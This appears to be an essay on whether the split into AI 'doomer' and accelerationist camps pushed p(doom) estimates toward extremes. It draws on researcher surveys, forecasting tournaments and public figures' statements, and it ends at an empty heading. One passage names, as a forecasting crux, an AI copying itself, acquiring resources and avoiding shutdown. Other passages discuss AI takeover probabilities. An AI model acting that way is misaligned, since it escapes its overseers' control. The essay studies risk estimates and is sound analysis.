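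Selection can also make it look as if opinions have changed over time. If both sides start insulting moderates and only 1% of moderates still speak, the audience hears 20 extreme people and 9 moderate ones. The extreme share of speakers has risen from 53% to 69%, so anyone tracking public statements would report that opinion had polarized. Paying the speakers for accuracy would not reveal the mistake, because they already mean what they say. The same mistake can occur in surveys if people with strong views are more willing to reply, which is a concern with Field's survey.

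### Would the same happen with AI forecasts?

The experiments on discussion and payment covered subjects other than AI risk, such as de Gaulle and inflation. They show that belonging to a camp can change what people believe and what they say they believe, but not that it has changed anyone's p(doom).

Group polarization would apply to the camps only if their members heard mostly one side. That is doubtful for people who spend their days arguing with opponents on Twitter, and e/accs and effective altruists went to some of the same parties. The experiment with 455 undergraduates suggests that these encounters should have narrowed the gap if they were real discussions, though trading insults may not have that effect.

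The prediction also depends on which direction counts as more extreme. In the laboratory, a group moves away from the middle of the scale. The middle of a probability scale is 50%, so a group of doomers who average 20% would become more extreme in that sense by lowering their estimate. Predicting a rise requires the additional, reasonable assumption that a camp's cause sets the direction, because its members share arguments for danger and admire people who take danger seriously.

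The experiments were also brief, while people belong to a camp for years. The pressure might build up over that time, or it might fade once everyone has heard all the arguments.

Expressive responding, or giving an answer to show loyalty rather than to report a belief, needs an audience that treats the answer as a sign of loyalty. People often state their p(doom) to such an audience, publicly and under their own names, which should make the temptation stronger than in an anonymous survey. But the chance of extinction is hard to check, and Stein and colleagues found that payment did not remove partisan bias on hard-to-check claims, so some of the numbers that look like shows of loyalty may be sincere.

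Researchers can't get honest answers about extinction by paying people for accuracy. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that AI kills everyone can collect only if it doesn't, so her most profitable answer is 0%, whatever she believes. Payments could work for forecasts of nearer events, such as what AI systems will be able to do next year, but a person might be honest about those and still misstate her p(doom).

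Camp and number may also be linked because people choose a camp that fits the number they already hold. Someone who concludes that AI will probably kill everyone has a reason to seek out others who think so, and someone who finds the idea absurd will get on better with its critics. Long before 2023, Yudkowsky was alarmed and Ng was dismissive. A third factor could also produce both the camp and the number. For example, a belief that AI will improve suddenly may raise a person's p(doom) and also draw her towards the doomers.

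A difference between the camps' averages is therefore not evidence of group pressure by itself. Detecting pressure requires estimates from the same people before and after they joined, ideally compared with estimates from similar people who never did. Even that comparison can mislead, because a person's estimate can change without any new evidence, as Christiano admitted of his own. If people tend to join the doomers when their estimates happen to be unusually high, those estimates will usually fall afterwards, which could hide real upward pressure from the group.

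## Did stated estimates move toward the extremes after 2023?

If belonging to a camp pushed people's estimates toward the extremes, the same people answering the same question would give more answers near 0% and more at 50% or above after the camps formed. The earlier answers should come from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the later ones from the summer of 2023 or after, when both the doomers' warnings and the accelerationists' response were well known.

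Nobody appears to have directly measured whether p(doom) estimates moved toward the extremes after 2023. The closest evidence comes from surveys that asked successive samples of AI researchers the same question, forecasts recorded shortly before ChatGPT's release, and a project in which people worried about AI risk and skeptics debated for weeks. Some public figures have also stated their p(doom) more than once.

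### AI researchers in 2022 and 2023

In 2016 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, began surveying authors from leading machine learning conferences. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports responses from 738 researchers, collected between June and August 2022. In October 2023 the group wrote to authors from six conferences and journals instead of two, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

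Nearly all respondents divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Some randomly chosen respondents also estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Others estimated the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause such an outcome.

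| Question and measure | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome: median | 5% | 5% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome: mean | 14% | 9% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome: share giving at least 10% | 48% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or similar: median | 5% | 5% |
| AI causes extinction or similar: mean | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| AI causes extinction or similar: standard deviation | 22.1 points | 23 points |
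| Loss of control causes it: median | 10% | 10% |
| Loss of control causes it: mean | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| Loss of control causes it: standard deviation | 26.2 points | 26 points |

The answers to the direct questions hardly changed. Their standard deviation, which would have grown if researchers' estimates had moved toward opposite extremes, rose by less than a point on one question and fell slightly on the other. However, only 149 people answered the first direct question in 2022, so the true change in its mean could have been anything from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 4.

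The share of researchers giving at least 10% on the outcome question fell by ten points, too much to be explained by chance. By this measure, researchers became less worried in the same year that public alarm grew. Skeptics may have persuaded some of them, but answers to the direct questions show no matching fall. 2022 may also have been the unusual year, since the mean in 2016 was also 9%. The wider range of conferences probably doesn't explain the change, because the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences had similar opinions to the rest.

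#### Answers at the two ends

In 2022, 25% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of exactly 0%. The headline results for 2023 show only that 42% gave it less than 5%, but AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so anyone can count the zeros. Some of the zeros may be rounded answers, since a person who thinks the chance is one in a million has to type 0.0001% and make the other four answers add up to 99.9999%, and many would put 0% instead.

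The published figures give more information about the top of the scale. In 2023, one respondent in ten gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 25% or more, so at most one in ten gave it 50% or more. For the direct question about extinction, the median was 5% and the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points in both years. The bottom of that range was at most 5%, which puts the top at 24% or lower, so at most a quarter of respondents gave 50% or more, both before and after the camps formed.

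If estimates start low, equally strong shifts toward both extremes would also raise the mean. Suppose everyone starts at 5%, then half become doomers and triple their odds, while the other half become accelerationists and divide theirs by three. The doomers would be at 13.6% and the accelerationists at 1.7%, for a mean of 7.7%. The surveys show no such rise. They could still have missed a shift on only one side, because a skeptic who goes from 1% to 0.01% divides her odds by about 100 but barely changes the mean or standard deviation.

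The preprint's one apparent sign of a deep split looks like an error. Among people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, 71% reportedly gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought about them little. But the same appendix gives a median of 5% for those who had thought more, which is impossible if 71% of them were above 10%. On the direct questions, the two groups' medians were 9% and 5% respectively, a much smaller difference.

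#### Attitudes to the other side

The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, includes a question about how respondents saw people who worried about AI. In 2022, 59% thought that such concerns came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research, compared with 55% in 2023. If the researchers had been choosing sides, that share should have risen rather than fallen.

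Most researchers also held neither camp's position on speed. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 what pace of progress would make people most optimistic about humanity's future, 16% chose "much faster", 5% chose "much slower", and about 80% chose roughly the current speed or a moderate change. Of the researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

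#### How far the surveys can be trusted

Critics doubted the level of concern that AI Impacts reported, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Only 15% of the people contacted in 2023 took part, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that the invitation did not mention risk, that about 95% of those who began the survey finished it, and that respondents who had barely thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%. The last point is the most persuasive, because such people are unlikely to have joined out of fear. A bias equally strong in both years would distort the reported level of concern but not the change between them.

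The survey's dates are a bigger limitation. The 2023 survey closed on 24 October, eight days after Andreessen published his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* and more than three weeks before OpenAI's board fired Altman. It could capture the effect of that spring's warnings about AI and the first replies to them, but not the effect of the later period when p(doom) became a familiar way to show which side someone was on. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, and its *FAQ* listed the results as "coming soon". The journal article, published in October 2025, still compares only 2022 and 2023.

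### The gap before ChatGPT

Worried experts and skeptical forecasters already disagreed widely about AI risk before most people had heard of either camp. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions, estimated the chances of various disasters, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another.

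Grace and colleagues report that the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for the median AI expert and 4.75% for the median specialist in existential risk. The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. The relative gap was larger for extinction by 2030, where the AI experts' median was 200 times as high (0.02% against 0.0001%).

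Individual estimates differed much more than the medians. Among superforecasters who gave a nonzero answer, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. Most of the AI experts gave estimates between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. Some people were therefore already giving extreme estimates in 2022, before the split between "e/acc" and "doomer".

The institute rewarded the tournament's participants for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, but few of them changed their minds. They were about as hard to persuade, before the camps had really formed, as a skeptic who ignores good arguments in 2026, so loyalty to a camp may not explain that skeptic's resistance.

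### Eight weeks of argument

The tournament's organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, wanted to know why the disagreement had persisted after so much discussion. In April and May 2023, just after the pause letter, they ran a follow-up called *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* with 22 people recruited because they disagreed about the danger. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts in the field, and the 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts.

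The participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and talking to people on the other side. The median skeptic put in about 80 hours, compared with about 31 for the median concerned participant. Their task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates, and especially ones that events would settle by 2030.

| Group | Median chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | At the end |
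|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Each group's median moved slightly toward the other's. The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but the concerned group's median odds were still about 210 times the skeptics', down from about 330 times. The discussion may have caused little of even that shift, since unusually high or low estimates tend to become less extreme anyway, and many participants did not attribute their changes to anything they had heard during the project.

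These results fit badly with both the idea that contact between the camps drives people further apart and the hope that it brings them together. The undergraduates in the earlier experiment did move closer, but the 22 participants here already knew the topic very well. Their best short-term crux was whether evaluators would discover by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, and learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The subtitle of the journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), refers to exploring the "limits" of such collaborations.

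At the end of the project, the skeptics and the concerned group differed by a factor of more than 160 over existential catastrophe by 2100, but they were much closer on a broader question about the next 1,000 years. The skeptics gave a median of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, to AI causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing in that period. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) made this a headline finding. Some people who appear to belong to the 0% camp may mainly think the danger is far away.

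This was a small, moderated project with paid participants, unlike an argument on Twitter, so it can't rule out that public quarrels push people apart. But it does show that two groups with very different estimates could hear the best case against their views for weeks, at the height of the alarm, without moving much closer together or further apart.

### What the forecasters learned later

In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts whose outcomes were known by then. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. More accurate experts were neither more nor less worried about extinction than less accurate ones, so accuracy on these forecasts gives no reason to prefer either side's p(doom).

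The superforecasters and the experts had both underestimated how soon an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that it would happen by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. A skeptic whose low p(doom) depended on slow progress then had a good reason to raise it, regardless of what her friends thought.

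The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public over three years. This is the right design for measuring a drift toward the extremes, but the panel started two years after the camps formed. The first question it repeated, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, was about AI's effect on society by 2040, not about extinction.

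In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of a global catastrophe, defined as an AI-related disaster that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median estimates under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030.

| Catastrophe happens by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
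|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The 2022 tournament included nearly the same question without specifying the pace of progress. Its AI experts gave a median of 12% by 2100, and its superforecasters about 2%. The 2026 experts were therefore no more pessimistic than those of 2022, even when assuming rapid progress. The two groups are not strictly comparable, because many of the tournament's experts had ties to effective altruism and the newer panel draws on a wider range of people. Still, a general shift toward high estimates should have shown up at least slightly in the newer panel's answers.

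The panel also forecast smaller disasters. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance, and the median expert 62%, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters are known as skeptics about extinction, yet they gave the higher probability here. Skeptics who were simply repeating their camp's position would more likely have dismissed both dangers.

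### Inside the worried community

A survey of AI researchers in general could miss a change among the minority who identify with a camp. Two surveys of people who work on AI risk give some evidence about one camp. In 2021, 44 respondents gave a median probability of 30% that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. In February 2026, 59 attendees at a meeting for leaders in the field gave a median probability of 25% to human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

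The fall from 30% to 25% means little, because the questions differed and the 2021 wording includes outcomes that everyone survives. But the later answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and only nine of the 59 respondents gave 70% or more. If group pressure was driving estimates toward 100%, it should have been visible among these respondents, who had organised their careers around the danger and been mocked for three years as "doomers".

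Nobody has run a similar pair of surveys among committed accelerationists, and few of them have published any estimate. It isn't known whether their estimates fell or stayed the same, or whether they had formed any at all.

Surveying a different group can also make estimates appear to shift dramatically. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people at a Harvard talk answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey of researchers. The attendees' median before the talk was about 50%, compared with the researchers' 5%. This doesn't show that p(doom) rose tenfold between the surveys, because the attendees had chosen to go to a talk on the subject, the organisers had changed the question's wording, and attendees ticked a range whereas researchers typed a number.

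After the talk, the Harvard audience's median estimate was about 70%. The talk seems to have moved that audience further than eight weeks of discussion moved the 22 forecasters. People who have just formed an estimate may be much easier to sway than people who have defended one for years, so any effect of the camps could be strongest among newcomers. None of the repeated surveys follow newcomers.

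### Public figures who gave more than one estimate

In the table below, "outward" means toward higher probabilities for the worried and lower probabilities for the skeptical. The estimates refer to different events, so the wording of each matters as much as the number.

| Person | Earlier statement | Later statement | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | April 2022: survival is "unattainable" | September 2025: everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods | None, already at the end |
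| Paul Christiano | 2019: misaligned AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10% | April 2023: 22% for an AI takeover, 46% for irreversible ruin | Unclear, different events |
| Dan Hendrycks | About 2021: 20% | 2023: above 80% | Outward |
| Scott Alexander | March 2023: 33% | April 2025: about 20% | Inward |
| Elon Musk | 2017: a 5–10% chance of making AI safe | 2024: 10–20% that AI ends humanity. 2025: 20% for "annihilation" | Inward, if the 2017 remark implied a high p(doom) |
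| Geoffrey Hinton | March 2023: AI wiping out humanity is "not inconceivable". Later: 10% | December 2024: 10–20% for extinction within 30 years | Slightly outward |
| Dario Amodei | October 2023: 10–25% that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | September 2025: 25% that things go "really, really badly" | To the top of his earlier range |
| Max Tegmark | June 2023: above 10% | 2025: above 90% | Outward or none |
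| Yoshua Bengio | July 2023: about 20% for a catastrophe | January 2026: much more optimistic, no figure | Inward by an unknown amount |
| Yann LeCun | June 2023: less likely than extinction by asteroid | October 2024: the threat is "complete B.S." | None |

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is the clearest example of someone whose estimate moved toward the extremes. But most of that change had happened by 2023, when the accelerationist camp was only starting to form, so a reaction against it can hardly explain the change. He may have been responding to the AI systems of those years, to the people around him, or to both.

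The other upward movements are slight or doubtful. When a BBC interviewer asked Hinton whether he had changed his view, he said "not really". He had also said in 2024 that his own figure was above 50% before he allowed for other experts' opinions, so a change in his public range need not reflect a change in his reasoning. Amodei's 25% had always been part of his range. Tegmark's "above 10%" in 2023 is compatible with 90%, because he was giving a minimum high enough to win a debate.

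Yudkowsky presents a different problem because he already considered survival unattainable, so his estimate could not become more extreme. LeCun's estimate, at the other end, could hardly become more extreme either. Journalists most often used these two men to mark the ends of the scale, and both had reached their positions without the influence of the 2023 camps.

Christiano's 46% in 2023 answered a much broader question than his 10% in 2019, so the two figures don't show that his estimate rose. The closest match to the 2019 figure is his 22% for an AI takeover, but that is the chance of an event, while the 2019 figure was how much of its value the future would lose on average. He warned in 2019 that his numbers were largely made up, so the difference between 10% and 22% could be noise.

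Ten famous people are a poor sample. Someone whose estimate fell from 40% to 15% might stop getting interview invitations, and then nobody would record the lower estimate.

### How much can be put down to the camps?

Group loyalty isn't needed to explain some of the movement. AI improved much faster than most forecasters expected, and the 2026 panel's estimates show how much that could affect an expert's overall estimate. Suppose an expert gives catastrophe a 2% chance if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If she thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, her overall estimate is 3.6%. If new systems convince her that the chance of rapid progress is 60%, her estimate rises to 6.8%, although she hasn't changed her mind about how dangerous either future would be.

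Surveyed researchers gave the same median chance of extinction in 2022 and 2023, which is slightly surprising because their date for an even chance of AI outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. One reason may be that the version of the extinction question repeated from 2022 had no deadline, so expecting a catastrophe sooner would not make it more likely overall.

The form of a question can strongly affect the estimates people give. Grace and colleagues mention a test in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Those who saw examples of very unlikely events, with their odds, gave much lower estimates. AI researchers are probably less suggestible, but a reader who compares a podcast answer from 2022 with a survey answer from 2026 can't assume that the difference reflects different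 beliefs.

The public impression of polarization comes more from a change in who was speaking than from people changing their minds. In 2022, few newspapers reported anyone's p(doom). By 2024, readers could find lists of estimates ranging from Andreessen's 0% to Yudkowsky's more than 95%, but neither extreme view was new, and the median researcher's estimate had stayed at 5%.

On this evidence, the camps had no detectable effect on the spread of AI researchers' estimates up to October 2023. A small effect could have gone undetected, such as a shift of three or four points in the mean or a drop from 1% to a tiny fraction of 1% among skeptics. Thinner evidence from the period since then also suggests no strong effect. The worried community's median stayed near 25–30%, a broader panel of experts was no gloomier than the tournament's experts had been, and some public figures raised their estimates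 while others lowered them. The split is unlikely to have pushed estimates in general strongly toward 0% and 100%, though it may have pushed those of newcomers or committed accelerationists.

The camps may also have kept people from changing their estimates. Since 2022 AI has advanced faster than the skeptics expected, which should have raised some low estimates, and models have been easier to steer than many doomers feared, which should have lowered some high ones. If people kept their old figures because changing them would have looked disloyal, every survey described here would show stable estimates. Participants in the 2022 tournament were reluctant to change their estimates, which suggests that people can be reluctant without belonging to a camp, but the tournament can't show whether belonging to one made them more so.

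## How should a reader use a probability stated by a camp member?

Economists have started to build on the p(doom) figures that doomers and accelerationists argue over. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for much faster economic growth. They divide the path to catastrophe into steps:

- p₁ is the chance that AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people arrives within the chosen period.
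- p₂ is the chance that such an AI then takes over the important decisions.
- p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing when it takes over.
- p₄ is the chance that goals which started out well go wrong later and nobody can correct them.

Catastrophe can come from bad goals at the start or from good goals that go bad, so

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

To show what these inputs might look like, Growiec and Prettner took nine estimates from the *List of p(doom) values* by PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI. For each estimate, they chose values of p₁ to p₄ that produce roughly the same total. Five of the nine are below.

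| Person | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Result | Figure on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | – | 95% | Above 95% |
| Hinton | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 48% | 50% |
| Bengio | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 20% |
| Amodei | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 10–25% |
| LeCun | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01% | Below 0.01% |

Growiec and Prettner call the experts' figures "guesstimates", say that the four inputs are their own illustrations and not the views of the people named, and decline to predict the true p(doom). The rows for Bengio and Amodei show why the inputs matter. Their totals are almost equal, but in one row powerful AI may never arrive, while in the other it certainly arrives but probably leaves people in charge.

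Their main result doesn't depend on the list. If AI would raise growth to 30% a year, a planner with fairly high risk aversion would accept at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. (The text of the paper has 0.0028%, but the table has 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) With somewhat lower risk aversion, the limit is 45%. The limits differ so much because, at the higher risk aversion, extra wealth soon adds almost nothing to wellbeing, so no boom can make up for a serious risk of extinction.

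The list matters more when they estimate how much consumption the planner would give up to remove the risk. They set p₃ and p₄ at 1% each, which they describe as in line with LeCun's estimate, and find that the planner would give up about a quarter of all consumption. But this calculation starts after an AI takeover, when those inputs imply a total risk of about 2%. That is 200 times the figure on the list, because a takeover is itself very unlikely in LeCun's row, so someone who shares his view would give up far less.

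### Who is on the list

PauseAI's list of probabilities names 22 people, and LeCun is the only one who puts the risk below 5%. Ng, Andreessen, Belrose and Pope are missing. So is Mitchell, who declined to give a number, and a list of percentages leaves out anyone who thinks the question can't be answered with one. The thousands of machine learning researchers who answered the 2023 survey get one line, the same as the blogger Scott Alexander. The list therefore over-represents famous people who were willing to state a number, most of them worried, and this selection effect can make a small group sound like a majority.

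PauseAI is open about its purpose. It compares the estimates with the odds of dying from Russian roulette or a gunshot wound to the chest, and ends by inviting readers to join. It also warns that people use different definitions and often don't give a time limit.

Such warnings are easily lost when people copy the numbers. Growiec and Prettner list Hinton at 50%, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists him at 10–20%, though both cite PauseAI. Growiec and Prettner also write that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, "quotes" 5–50%. Legg gave that range in 2011, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An interviewer had asked him how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction or suffering. Legg answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for the period within a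 year of roughly human-level AI, and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

### How far a statement should move a reader

Suppose a doomer says that her p(doom) is 50%. Whether this should worry a listener depends on how much more likely she is to say it if she has strong reasons than if she doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the listener multiplies the odds that her reasons are strong by that ratio:

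new odds = old odds × P(statement, given strong reasons) / P(statement, given no strong reasons)

All the inputs in the example below are invented. The listener starts with a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, that the speaker has strong reasons for a high estimate.

| Speaker who says "50%" | Chance of saying it with strong reasons | Chance of saying it without them | Ratio | Listener's new probability of strong reasons |
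|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doomer among doomers | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| An accelerationist among accelerationists | 50% | 5% | 10 | 53% |

An accelerationist with strong reasons to think AI catastrophe is likely may still keep quiet, because her friends won't like the number. If she does state a high probability, it is much better evidence than the same statement from a doomer, because she would hardly ever make it without strong reasons. Likewise, an estimate of 0.01% is weak evidence from an accelerationist but deserves a hearing when it comes from a doomer.

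The last column gives the probability that the reasons are strong, not p(doom). If the listener would put p(doom) at 30% given strong reasons and at 2% otherwise, her p(doom) starts at 4.8%. The doomer's statement raises it to 6%, and the accelerationist's raises it to about 17%.

Copied statements add no evidence, and neither do repeated arguments. If nine more doomers say 50% because the first one did, the listener should stay at 14%. Treating all ten statements as independent would wrongly take her to 87%.

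Real speakers are harder to classify, as Hubinger's September 2026 estimate of more than 10% shows. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that people saw the estimate, which came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as either a communications blunder or fear marketing. If it was a blunder, he said something that could harm his employer, which people rarely do without a reason. If it was marketing, he might have said it anyway, and the ratio would be close to 1. Axios adds that influential people in AI had given similar figures for years, which makes the share sale a poor explanation for the number. But that means the number was normal among his colleagues in alignment research, so it went against his company's apparent interest more than against his camp.

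A statement can surprise people without doing the speaker much harm. A famous skeptic who announces that he now fears extinction may lose some friends but gain a larger audience. His statement is good evidence if he had little to gain from making it unless he believed it.

### Questions to ask about a number

It helps most to check what event the number refers to, and by when. AI Impacts keeps a list that states the event beside each estimate, including two from 2020 by the philosopher Toby Ord. He gave 10% for an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120, and 20% for humanity failing to survive and stay in charge of its future if somebody creates something more intelligent than people this century. The figures are consistent if he thought there was about an even chance of somebody creating such a thing this century. A reader who saw only the numbers might think he had doubled his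 estimate.

Different definitions of doom can also hide agreement. In a comment on Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a reader imagined Alice, who says 90%, and Bob, who says 5%. Both think AI will very probably take power away from humanity, and neither is especially worried that it will kill everyone. Their numbers differ because only Alice counts the loss of power as doom.

The meaning of a stated probability also depends on whether the speaker assumes that people will act to prevent a catastrophe. PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, puts his p(doom) at 40% and says the other 60% consists largely of "we can pause". He would presumably give a higher figure if he thought a pause was impossible. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* objects to single figures because they don't distinguish people who think nobody can prevent a catastrophe from people who think humanity could prevent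 one but won't.

#### Own view or all things considered

A person can also report two probabilities for the same event. Her own-view estimate comes from her own reasoning, before she gives any weight to people who disagree. Her all-things-considered estimate also takes their opinions into account.

In June 2024, Hinton gave two estimates of the existential threat from AI. His own was above 50%, but he said he didn't usually state it because other people thought the threat was lower. After taking account of the opinions of everyone he knew, he arrived at 10–20%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes only the higher figure, while Axios and The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* quote only the lower one. Each quotation is accurate, but the choice of figure determines whether he appears to think an existential catastrophe is more likely than not.

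Michael Aird, in *Independent impressions*, recommends keeping track of both one's own view and one's all-things-considered belief. He bases his decisions on his all-things-considered beliefs but sometimes reports his own view, partly to avoid information cascades. Suppose two researchers, whose own views are 50% and 2%, each move to about 12% out of respect for the other. Someone who hears "12%" from both might think they reached it independently, when their own views differ sharply. Hinton's own view is the one to use for judging how strong his reasons seem to him. His 10–20% is more useful to a reader who wants a single figure to adopt, but that reader shouldn't average it with his colleagues' estimates, because Hinton has already taken those into account.

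#### Reasons, history and gain

A probability is easier to test when it comes with reasons. A reader can test it by asking what would change it. Suppose a skeptic puts p(doom) at one in a million. She says she would raise it to one in a thousand if AI caused a cyberattack that shut down a national power grid, and she thinks such an attack has a 1% chance. These answers contradict each other, because the cyberattack scenario alone contributes 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times her total.

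An estimate the speaker gave before joining a camp can also help, because she had less reason then to please its members. Legg gave his 5–50% long before 2023. If the estimate has changed since, as Hendrycks's did, it also matters what the speaker learned in between, because AI changed over the same period.

Finally, a reader should ask what the speaker gains from making the statement. Huang sells chips to AI companies, LeCun has founded a company based on a rival approach, and Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to promote. A person with no financial interest may still want the approval of friends. Any such gain lowers the ratio in the calculation above, but it doesn't make the statement false.

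### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't rely on these probabilities at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they describe three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic and argue that none of them works for extinction by AI.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases, as an insurer does with car accidents, but nothing similar enough to extinction by AI has happened. Another is to use a trustworthy model. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they know how often small ones hit the Earth and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government. That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting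 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, and the written explanations were mostly speculation.

A good track record might make someone's judgment more credible, but probably not about AI risk. If a forecaster were perfect except that she never went below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events, it would take about 100 million forecasts under a common scoring rule to show that she was worse than a perfect forecaster.

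That figure overstates the difficulty because it comes from mixing her rare events with many ordinary ones. Someone who looked only at her 1% forecasts could catch her much sooner. If 300 of them were independent and none of the events happened, she would already look suspect, since that would happen only about one time in twenty if 1% were the right probability. The main obstacle is that nobody can collect 300 events that resemble extinction by AI, and better scoring can't fix that.

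Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument is stronger. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and a guess that reasonable people can reject is not enough. They want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, but they want forecasters to concentrate on nearer events, such as AI's economic effects.

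#### Decisions still need an estimate

The main reply is that a government can't avoid making a judgment about the risk. Leaving AI companies alone is also a decision, and it makes sense only if the danger is low enough. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgment themselves when they say restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One of their readers commented that uncertainty "cuts both ways", and that if the forecasts are so unreliable, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident in that claim. The reader asked whether policies should also do some good if the risk turns out to be high.

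Another reply is that vague words hide disagreement. When the intelligence analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what probabilities they attached to common phrases, they gave widely different answers. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They use her remark to show that people interpret the same number differently, and add that 15% is about a thousand times too high for them to call it techno-optimistic. But without the number, nobody would have known that she and they meant such different things by "optimist".

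I think Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can tell a true 10% from a true 20%, and that a government shouldn't treat either as a measurement. But many decisions don't require that much precision. The lives-lost calculation depended only on whether p(doom) was above or below 1.25%. In Growiec and Prettner's model, moving from 10% to 20% doesn't change the decision whether the limit is 0.28% or 45%. The planner's attitude to risk matters more than the difference between the two estimates.

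There is also more evidence about the early steps than in 2024. Axios describes large recent gains in AI's autonomy, its skill in cyberattacks and its ability to speed up AI research. These gains are relevant to whether very powerful AI will arrive, and perhaps to whether it could take over, but much less relevant to what its goals would be.

### The same discount for low numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly discuss reasons estimates might be too high. They defend this in a footnote, arguing that people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for deciding who must justify a policy, but it doesn't help a reader judge which estimates are accurate. People also use low estimates to justify policies, including ones that expose everybody to a risk they didn't choose.

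Very low probabilities can depend on guesses as much as very high ones. In Growiec and Prettner's table, three of the inputs for LeCun are 1%. If each were 10%, p(doom) would rise from 0.01% to almost 1%. LeCun's confidence that there won't be a takeover deserves as much scrutiny as Yudkowsky's confidence that one would end badly.

A stated probability of exactly 0% or 100% is a special problem because no new evidence could change it. Zero odds, for example, remain zero when multiplied by any likelihood ratio. Growiec and Prettner describe LeCun's estimate in their text as "a confident 0%", but their table lists it as below 0.01%, which new evidence could still raise.

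#### Why averaging doesn't help

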